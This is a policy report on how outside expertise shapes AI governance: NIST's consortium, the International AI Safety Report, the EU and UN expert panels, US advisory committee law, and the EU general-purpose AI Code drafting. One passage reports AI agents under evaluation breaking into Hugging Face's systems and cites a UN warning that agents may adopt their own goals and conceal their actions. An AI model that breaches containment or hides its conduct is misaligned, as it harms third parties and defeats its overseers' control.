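Organisations could apply in the first round from 2 November 2023 to 15 January 2024. They sent more than 600 letters, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and more than 200 of them were members by 8 February 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* put the membership at more than 290 in December 2024, and NIST's later figure is more than 280. Fewer than half of the letters therefore led to membership. The figures don't show how many applicants NIST turned down and how many lost interest or disliked the contract.

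NIST expected to take new applications in 2025 but did not call for members again until May 2026. It now accepts letters of interest at any time, including from abroad, and plans to review them about twice a year. NIST recruits for consortia on other subjects in much the same way. In May 2026 it also invited letters for a different consortium, due to start work on 25 August, through a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette.

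Taking applicants in order of arrival favours organisations, such as trade associations, that employ people to read the gazette and answer quickly. Tenants' groups generally have no such staff. The advantage was probably largest in the first round, which had a deadline, and is smaller now.

The bigger limitation is that the procedure is not designed to balance interests. US law requires a federal advisory committee's members to be fairly balanced in their points of view. Under the consortium's founding notice, however, work would start once NIST had enough letters "to address all the necessary components and capabilities". This condition covers only skills, so if companies could supply every skill on the list, NIST's rules would give it no reason to look for anyone else.

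### Who joined

NIST (2024) published a list of the first members in February 2024. It has 224 different entries, which divide as follows.

| Kind of member | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Trade and industry groups | 14 | 6% |
| Universities and their institutes | 38 | 17% |
| Other non-profits | 52 | 23% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |

Each entry counts as one member, so two universities count twice because each has two institutes on the list. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that NIST listed twice, counts once. Non-profits that mainly serve companies are in the second row. A few cases are debatable, such as MLCommons, which has both company and university members, but moving them would change the shares by only a percentage point or two.

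Business therefore had nearly three fifths of the places. Civil society had less than the 23 per cent shown, because that row also includes hospitals, research contractors and the New York Public Library. About a dozen entries are groups that mainly serve workers, consumers, minorities or technology users, including the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Roughly another dozen are non-profits that study advanced AI or its dangers, such as METR and SaferAI.

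The 117 companies don't all want the same thing. The list included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Wells Fargo, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. A bank that buys AI systems might well want tougher tests than the company selling them. NIST also doesn't mention votes in its public terms. It decides what to use, and warns members that it can't promise to use everything they submit.

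A company can still benefit from having more staff. When volunteers draft a text together, the result tends to reflect the views of whoever had time to write. Microsoft could assign an engineer to every task group, while the National Fair Housing Alliance would probably struggle to staff one. When the members first met in person, in December 2024, NIST's director Laurie Locascio praised them for "selflessly working with one another". Some members no doubt were selfless, but a company that helps design a test also benefits by learning early what the test will be.

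### A contract made for joint research

Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a kind of contract Congress created in 1986 to help companies develop technology with federal laboratories. For example, a laboratory that has invented a sensor and a manufacturer that wants to turn it into a product can use a CRADA to share staff, equipment and data, and to agree in advance who will own the results. The contract suits partners who have the same goal and can each contribute something, so it is an odd fit for a rights group that joins to argue about what NIST should measure.

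NIST's notices mention no membership fee, and PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, describes joining as free. Members contribute expertise, data, models, infrastructure or meeting space. Under the CRADA statute, a laboratory can give its partners almost any resource except money, so a charity has to fund its own staff time unless NIST pays for it through another arrangement, such as a grant.

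*Intellectual property.* Under the statute governing CRADAs, a partner can normally keep the inventions its own staff make, while the government gets a free licence to use them. The partner can also get an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to an invention that the laboratory's staff helped to make. These rights matter a good deal for a sensor but less for a test method, which is useful only if many people adopt it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) refer readers to the CRADA itself for the detailed terms, and NIST offers the template to qualifying applicants.

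The statute forbids a laboratory to disclose a partner's trade secrets and allows it to withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years. This confidentiality is probably the best argument for using a CRADA. A developer would never describe a safeguard's failure in a public comment, but under a CRADA it can tell NIST without telling its competitors. However, outsiders cannot then check what the developer said or how NIST interpreted it. The founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The application page, as NIST revised it in October 2026, has nearly the same sentence without those words.

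The contract also affects who can take part. Only legal entities can sign, so a professor has to join through a university, with approval from someone authorised to bind it. According to NIST's current FAQs, the agreement must name every individual who contributes, even informally or briefly, including people who help with the research but never deal with NIST. New team members, even a graduate student helping with the analysis for a week, can't start until NIST returns a signed amendment.

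Because everyone must be named, NIST knows exactly who worked on what and for whom. The public doesn't gain from this, because the February 2024 list names only organisations. The rule also makes it harder to draw on people with practical experience, such as benefits caseworkers. A member group could add a caseworker to its team, but it would have to know well in advance that it needed one.

### From safety to adoption

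NIST began changing the consortium's purpose soon after President Trump returned to office. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills it wanted. NIST instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The agreement also left out NIST's earlier interest in tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

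NIST made similar, smaller edits to its website. In its account of the December 2024 meeting, NIST called the consortium a bridge between the government and "the technology industry, academia, and civil society" on AI safety research. A page last updated on 14 March 2025 repeats the sentence with "nonprofits" in place of "civil society" and without the word "safety". Other parts of the page still mention safe and trustworthy AI.

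NIST renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026 and announced that it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. The official notice, NIST (2026), cited the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as the mandate for the change. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms.

Deputy director Craig Burkhardt invited "technically capable organizations" to join, and NIST has narrowed the expertise that qualifies. The founding notice listed 17 areas. The current application page omits seven of them: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), fairness, the ways people and AI work together, and methods that study technology and society together. It adds one, security vulnerabilities. A housing group that could have applied as an expert on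 fairness in 2023 would now have to present the same knowledge as governance, data documentation or economic analysis.

Since the presidential order of September, the page has also used "super intelligence" for AI, so NIST now seeks experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). Giella explains that developers typically use the term for something beyond human abilities, but on this page it just replaces the old term.

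The planned work has changed less than the wording. NIST's FAQs describe six task groups:

- The testing group drafts a standard on how to check that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- The annotation group develops tools for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- The evaluation methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most.
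- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares ways of measuring whether AI creates risks in those fields.

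Several of these would have fitted the old consortium, which worked on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red teaming, and model safety and security. Synthetic content no longer has its own group, but PolicyRisk lists the authentication of digital content among the new focus areas, so the subject that Knight saw disappear in 2025 seems to have come back.

The intended users of some of the work have changed more. The "B" in BENGAL stands for bias, and its stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. A civil liberties group that knows a lot about biased systems may not want to help with that goal.

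In July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". Outsiders can't easily tell how far they have progressed, because NIST promises the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. Some work may be closed to most members too, since, according to PolicyRisk, NIST can set up separate groups for national security research and choose their participants at its sole discretion.

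### What members may say in public

NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* collects statements that members made about the consortium in 2024. Elizabeth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation". Civic Hacker, a software company, hoped for a critical look at how the public can use AI in ways that respect the experience of all communities. In its own announcement, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit, quoted its chief executive, Dan Correa, on reducing the risks to society from powerful new technologies.

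The 2026 amendment allows members to use one set statement, which says that the organisation is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science that will promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The statement also says that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any, and it refers readers to two official notices.

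NIST told members in its July FAQs to make no other public statements about the consortium and warned that it "will take appropriate action" if they do. They may repost NIST's own announcements. A member planning an op-ed must send the draft to the consortium's staff, who will have NIST's public affairs office review and clear it.

The FAQs don't specify which op-eds are covered. The agreement limits what members say about the consortium, so this probably means only op-eds about the consortium, which would leave members free to criticise AI companies or the government's AI policy. A cautious lawyer might still advise clearing anything close to the task groups' work, which would often include what a rights group writes about AI testing.

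NIST has good reason to control the use of its name. Some of the 2024 statements came close to advertising. Altana, which sells supply chain software, used its statement to call its product "the only dynamic AI-powered map of the global supply chain". Backpack Healthcare pointed out that it was the consortium's only company for children's mental health. A clinic choosing software might wrongly conclude that NIST had examined the product. NIST's measurements are useful because people believe it is impartial. Federal laboratories routinely forbid their research partners to imply an endorsement.

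But NIST could prevent false endorsements without preventing criticism. Suppose a housing group spends a year arguing that evaluations should cover the software landlords use to screen tenants, and the task group leaves that software out. Under the July rules, the housing group can't tell a reporter, or its own supporters in a newsletter, that it raised the matter and lost unless NIST clears the text first. NIST can still count the group among its members, which gives the work some credibility that the group can't publicly withdraw without leaving.

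The same wording is much less of a drawback for a company than for a rights group. A developer that loses an argument in a task group can still talk to officials privately, and it seldom wants a public dispute anyway. A rights group gets most of its power from publicity, and the ACLU's face recognition test would have achieved little without it.

The set text also requires members to describe the consortium's purpose in NIST's terms, so an organisation that joined in 2024 to work on safety can't give that as its reason for taking part.

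A narrower rule would meet most of NIST's needs. It would require members to include the sentence about endorsement, keep their membership out of marketing, protect confidential and dangerous information, and not reveal who said what in a meeting. Members could otherwise say what they had proposed and whether they agreed with the result. NIST might reply that a small staff can't judge hundreds of different statements, and that a single text is easy to enforce. That is fair, but clearing op-eds one at a time takes staff too. Under the current rules, a civil society group should join only if it expects to achieve more inside a task group than it loses by keeping quiet.

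### What the consortium has shaped

When the consortium was renamed, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the group's work had been hard to follow because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST's account of the December 2024 meeting is a partial exception. At that meeting, members presented work on a template for reporting how an organisation manages AI risks, ways of evaluating whether models help with chemical or biological misuse, and the difficulty of protecting models against deliberate abuse.

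Only the template has a clear link to a published NIST document. The consortium's template was meant to accompany the *Generative AI Profile*, a guide to the risks of generative AI and how to manage them, which NIST had already published in July 2024. NIST credits its Generative AI Public Working Group, an earlier and more open forum that met online, for help with the guide itself.

The consortium may have influenced other documents. For example, it had a group on synthetic content when NIST published a report on the subject in November 2024, but that doesn't show that members changed the report. The missing records also make it impossible to tell whether companies steered NIST's guidance through the consortium, as a critic might suspect from the membership figures.

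### Zero drafts

The testing group's work is meant to be easier to trace, because it feeds into what NIST calls a zero draft. This is a preliminary standard that NIST makes as thorough as it can, with outside help, and then hands to a private standards body. Such bodies write most technical standards in the United States, and NIST cannot make them accept its text.

NIST announced its zero drafts project in March 2025. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, gives two reasons for it. People who work with AI standards had told NIST that they needed some standards as soon as possible, and that drafting them required expertise from a much wider range of people. These aims are hard to meet together because consulting more people usually takes longer. Zero drafts are meant to help by gathering a wider range of views before the formal committee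 work begins.

NIST chose the first two topics, testing and documentation, after asking for suggestions. It published an outline of the testing standard in July 2025 and one of the documentation standard that September. The documentation outline, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), puts proposed content in ordinary type and NIST's reasoning in italics or boxes, so readers can object to the reasons for a choice as well as to the choice.

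Individuals can comment easily and without signing a CRADA, as can groups that want to stay free to criticise NIST. For the testing outline, NIST (2025) accepted marked-up copies, lists of concerns, letters or any other convenient form, and said that submissions would become part of the public record. Organisations could also gather people for a listening session to give their views aloud, again without a CRADA.

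The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, appeared in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September for a revision that may be the last. ANSI, the private institute that coordinates American standards, explains in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) that NIST will submit the final version to a standards organisation. The process has not been especially fast, since the first draft came 16 months after the project was announced and the private committee has yet to start.

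The consortium's new groups are very unlikely to have written the documentation draft, because it came out before they were due to resume work, but they may have helped revise it. They have more chance to shape the testing standard, because documentation was the first topic to reach a full draft. Members of the testing group could influence the draft standard before the public sees it. Outsiders would see the draft and could ask for the public comments, but would not know which passages came from a developer.

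For a small rights group, commenting may well be better than joining. It takes a few days rather than an ongoing commitment, and the group can publish its comments and complain if NIST ignores them. But the group gives up the chance to hear the engineers' objections and answer them while the text is being drafted. A non-profit with its own evaluation staff, such as METR, would lose more by staying out.

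The imbalance between companies and everyone else can return in the private standards body, because committees often meet for years and participants usually rely on their employers to pay for their time and travel. A committee could remove anything a civil society group had won in the zero draft. But NIST publishes its drafts, so anyone who obtains the finished standard can compare it with the zero draft and see what the committee removed.

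## Appointing individual experts to panels and reports

The members of NIST's consortium are organisations, and each decides which of its staff to send. Governments can instead appoint people in a personal capacity, which means they speak for themselves and can't send a colleague in their place. The appointing body can ask about each person's job, grants and shares, and can dismiss someone who takes a job that creates a conflict of interest. But these experts still have employers, so their independence depends largely on which employers the rules allow.

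### Four bodies and their status in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them. It grew out of the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report, according to its notice about the publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with help from more than 100 experts.

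The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for a two-year term (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its 60 members outnumber the AI Office's enforcement staff.

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members will serve until February 2029. They assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026, and the next annual report is due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

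The US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was set up to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports, and lasted less than a year. In April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members. Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Five came from non-profits, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The others were one academic and three public officials. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

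| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN panel | Homeland Security board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel | Experts apply | Experts apply, and governments can nominate | The department invited members |
| Who chooses | The UK government commissioned the chair | The Commission | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The secretary |
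| Ties that disqualify | No published rule in the report, but no writer works for a developer | A job with an AI provider, or a contract that could affect independence | Employment by the UN | None that kept developers out |
| Who is paid | The list of contributors doesn't show this | Members doing tasks for the AI Office | The founding resolution mentions only travel support | Members kept their ordinary jobs |
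| Who controls the text | The chair and writers | The panel | The panel | The department |
| What it can set in motion | Nothing directly | Alerts and requests for information | A yearly report to governments, and briefs | Advice that nobody had to follow |

### Picking the experts

Anyone with a doctorate or equivalent experience could apply for the EU panel, and the European Commission chose the members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of them to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each country if suitable people apply. The Commission's list of members includes 11 from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The quotas presumably kept out some strong candidates from Britain and America, where much of the expertise is.

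Governments had more influence over the UN panel. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The UN's record of the meeting shows that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

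The governments that nominate advisers to the Safety Report have less at stake, since their nominees can't change the text. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN as nominators. The list is the same as in the previous edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), except that it omits the United States, which had nominated an official from the Department of Commerce. Governments don't always nominate officials or academics. Japan's nominee in 2025 worked for Sony.

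These selection procedures have produced overlapping groups. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU panel. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, appear in the 2026 Safety Report as writers, advisers or reviewers. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know this subject well, but governments shouldn't treat agreement among the three bodies as three independent opinions.

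### Which ties rule someone out?

The EU has the strictest rule. A member of its panel can't work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that "could affect their independence". Without the independence condition, a chatbot subscription might disqualify someone, but the condition also means the AI Office has to judge whether a consultancy fee or a research contract matters.

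Applicants also fill in a declaration of interests, which the European Commission publishes if it appoints them. On the form in the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), they list current investments, as well as jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts from the past five years. They also list research support to their whole institution, which should reveal much of the company money that goes to computer science departments. Applicants have to disclose such money but can apparently still join. The same goes for past jobs, since two of the members, Jacob Hilton and Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI.

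The Commission pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rule on fees doesn't seem to cover this, so they may not be paid for the work most likely to embarrass the AI Office.

The UN relies on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest on its AI panel. The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and members to keep their disclosures up to date. An earlier draft, from the UN (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose. The resolution also allows no more than two members from the same country or employer. It doesn't exclude people who work for developers, and the panel's *Panel Members* page mentions the private sector among members' backgrounds.

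The resolution also leaves open who should judge a conflict of interest once a candidate has disclosed it. Ukraine said it abstained from the vote on the panel because Russia's nominee helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The other delegations could only accept or reject the whole list.

The panel's own funding is also a concern. The resolution invites companies and foundations to contribute, provided they do so publicly. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objected to support from a private fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth" and urged the panel to publish an itemised declaration of interests for each member, as the EU's medicines agency does.

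The practice for the Safety Report has to be inferred from its contributors' names and affiliations. None of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio lists an AI developer as an employer. The 2025 edition notes that one senior adviser, Pascale Fung, contributed "prior to taking up her role at Meta", which suggests she had to stop when she changed jobs.

### Commenting and deciding

Developers take part in the Safety Report as reviewers. The writers and the chair have full discretion over the content. They send a draft to the government-nominated panel, 24 senior advisers, and organisations from civil society and industry, then incorporate the feedback "where appropriate". Another 71 people reviewed the 2026 edition informally, including Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind.

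| Organisations that reviewed the report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 19 | 30 |
| Industry | 14 | 18 |

The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had not been on the 2025 list. No Chinese developer reviewed the 2026 edition, although Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had reviewed the 2025 edition.

Most of the 30 groups on the civil society list are research or policy institutes, such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. One, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry.

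Reviewers also have little influence over what a report leaves out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and his colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to focus on emerging risks from the most advanced systems, and left the broader concerns to others, including the UN panel. Bengio writes that they made this choice after extensive consultation, and a narrower report is easier to keep up to date. But the 2026 edition cut several of the subjects rights groups know best, even though the number of civil society reviewers rose by more than half.

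The report doesn't publish the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, whereas the UN's climate panel publishes both. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI got a paragraph softened, or whether the writers ignored a good objection from the Mozilla Foundation. The writers' independence makes the softening less likely, but it doesn't make them less likely to ignore a good objection.

On the UN panel, the 40 members write the assessments themselves. Governments can give their views at meetings but, unlike on the climate panel, have no vote on the wording. They also haven't given the panel rules for drafting reports or settling disagreements. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and administer those rules. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the British delegate asked the members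 to agree on their procedures and publish them.

### What the EU panel can set in motion

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both panels responded. On 21 September, the UN panel published a brief, which neither governments nor OpenAI had to act on. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

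The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then helped to write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. Companies risk a fine if they ignore such questions.

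The panel can also request information from a company on its own initiative. The member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If so, the Commission can send it to the company, and only the rapporteur and the members helping with the task see the reply.

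The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert about systemic risk can lead the Commission to designate the model, which gives its provider extra duties to assess risks and report serious incidents.

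An alert goes through these steps:

1. More than half the members, at least 31 of 60, vote for it, with reasons.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it arrives.
3. The office either closes the alert or, after telling the AI Board, where the member states sit, uses its enforcement powers.
4. If the office uses its powers, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise on the measures.

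The third step is the weak point. The AI Office has to give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The office also helps to run the panel's secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The panel can therefore force the office to look at a risk, but not to act on it. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings up to late November don't mention any alert.

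Companies take part in the EU system separately, through the AI Act's advisory forum. The forum has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026), and the law requires it to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. In November it elected one chair for each side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One is from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and the other is from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. Members discussed AI agents and AI companions at the AI Office's suggestion. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks, but it can't issue alerts.

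### The American law on outside advice

The United States has a general law on such bodies, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies when a federal agency, seeking advice, sets up or manages a group that includes outsiders. A House report on the bill warned that special interests could use committee seats to promote their private concerns.

The agency must balance the members' points of view, announce meetings in the Federal Register, let the public attend and submit statements, keep detailed minutes, and make the group's papers available. It can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or national security, but must explain why in writing.

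Balance is the hardest of these duties to enforce. In 1989 the consumer group Public Citizen lost a case in which it argued that a food safety committee lacked consumer advocates. One of the three appeal judges thought courts had no way to decide what a fair balance was.

Agencies can also classify members in a way that avoids scrutiny. Members appointed for their own expertise must follow government ethics rules and disclose financial interests, while those appointed to represent an industry or another group generally don't have to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies had classified experts as representatives even though they wanted the experts' own judgement.

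There are several legal ways to stay outside the Act altogether:

- Congress can exempt a committee, or let an agency do so.
- An agency can ask people for their individual views instead of a joint recommendation, as the US AI Safety Institute seems to have done at the Princeton listening session.
- A contractor can assemble the experts and send the agency a report.
- An agency can make federal officials the only members and invite outsiders to take part without a vote.

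The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, and the courts settled how far that exemption goes in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's 2001 energy task force. Its official members all worked for the government, but Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club sued for its records, alleging that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that an outsider counts as a member only with a vote, or with a veto if the group works by consensus. An executive can therefore attend the meetings and persuade everyone present without the Act applying. The Safety Report makes the same distinction between writers and reviewers, and the case shows how much influence someone can have without a formal say in the decision.

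The Act did not apply to the Homeland Security board because Secretary Mayorkas exempted it. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee by publishing a notice of its purpose and membership. The public therefore knew who the members were but had no right to attend its meetings or read the minutes.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024. It suggested responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Several board members ran companies that the framework applied to. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell whether Wiley and the other non-profit members won anything the chief executives opposed.

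### Should developers' staff have a vote?

The case for keeping AI company employees out of deciding roles is clearest for the EU panel. An Anthropic engineer with a vote on alerts would sometimes vote on whether her employer or a competitor should face an investigation. As a rapporteur, she could see a competitor's confidential documents. She could withdraw from those cases, but a handful of companies build most of the models the panel was set up to watch, so she would have little left to do. Even if she is honest, she may also find it hard to sign a report that could cost her colleagues their bonuses.

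The argument against excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that panels lose their knowledge. IAP, a network of science academies, says in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that these positions may give them insights a panel needs. It therefore prefers to judge each case separately. In AI, the most valuable knowledge is often about models that haven't been released. Bengio's writing team finished the 2025 Safety Report on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach. He had to add a note at the front of the report saying that AI had become more capable since it was written.

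But including OpenAI employees among the writers probably wouldn't have helped. They would have known about o3 but would almost certainly have had to keep it secret until the company announced it. Employees can still share practical experience, such as which tests are easy to game or which safeguards engineers don't trust. Former employees can supply much of that too, and the EU rule allows their appointment, though their knowledge becomes outdated. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, about 20 months before the Commission appointed him.

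A body that excludes developers therefore loses less if it has other ways of getting information. The EU panel can ask the AI Office to demand documents. It can also hold a hearing with companies and other outsiders if three members request one and the chair agrees. The Commission must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The Safety Report has no power to demand information, so it depends more on what its industry reviewers choose to reveal.

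## Drafting the EU code for general-purpose AI with a thousand participants

The EU keeps developers' employees off its scientific panel, but it had earlier invited developers to comment on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which tells them how to follow the law. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries could comment on the drafts. Critics say the developers got much of what they wanted, and they have some of the companies' lobbying papers as evidence.

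### What the Code does

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model carries systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models), its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, but the Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that laws of this type normally rely on harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. Those bodies haven't finished, and the Code is meant to help companies comply in the meantime, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025).

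The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can prove compliance by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. A company that doesn't sign must obey the same law and convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. In practice, a signatory may never have to test for a risk that the Code leaves out, so participants had reason to lobby over the wording.

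### Ten months and three drafts

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), issued on 30 July, was open to model providers, companies that build products on their models, other industry groups, rightsholders, civil society, academics and other independent experts. Participants first met online on 30 September and then split into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered identifying systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them within a company. The AI Office picked the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the group on technical measures.

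The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a cycle in which the chairs published a draft, participants commented in online meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs revised the text. In practice, the time for written comments varied.

| Text | Published | Time for written comments | Feedback forms received (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks | 354 |
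| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Nearly four weeks, over Christmas | 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The numbers of forms come from a document request by the researcher Mateus Carvalho through the website AsktheEU. General comments fell by more than half between the first draft and the third. Some participants probably switched to the separate form on risk assessment, and others may have been satisfied. But a small group that had commented twice and seen little change might have given up.

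Some of the hurry came from the law, which set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the AI Act entered into force. The Code came out ten weeks late. That was still three weeks before the duties took effect, as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Not all the trouble came from this deadline. Participants said they sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. The European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, complained privately to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure".

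### What happened to the comments

The AI Office gathered written comments through online surveys, and outside consultants helped review or summarise them for the chairs. Participants received a response in the next draft and at a plenary that closed each round. For the third draft, the chairs also set up a website with two lists of frequently asked questions and an explainer, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

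Unlike NIST with its testing outline, the AI Office didn't publish the comments or a reply to each. A group that had asked for a change could see whether the chairs had made the change, but not who had argued against it or why the chairs decided as they did.

Obtaining the comments has been slow. Carvalho requested them in December 2025, along with lists of participants and a description of the consultants' tasks. Two months later the Commission asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents. He replied that this was too few to research who had contributed what, and asked for hundreds of feedback forms and the minutes of five workshops. The Commission has since sent him several batches of files.

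### What the campaigners found

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the drafting. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on government and were looking for evidence of it. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on.

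The model providers' main advantage was a series of workshops that only they could attend, where they talked directly with the chairs. Fifteen American companies were on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the investigators' sources, the roughly 350 other organisations never received the minutes the AI Office had promised them.

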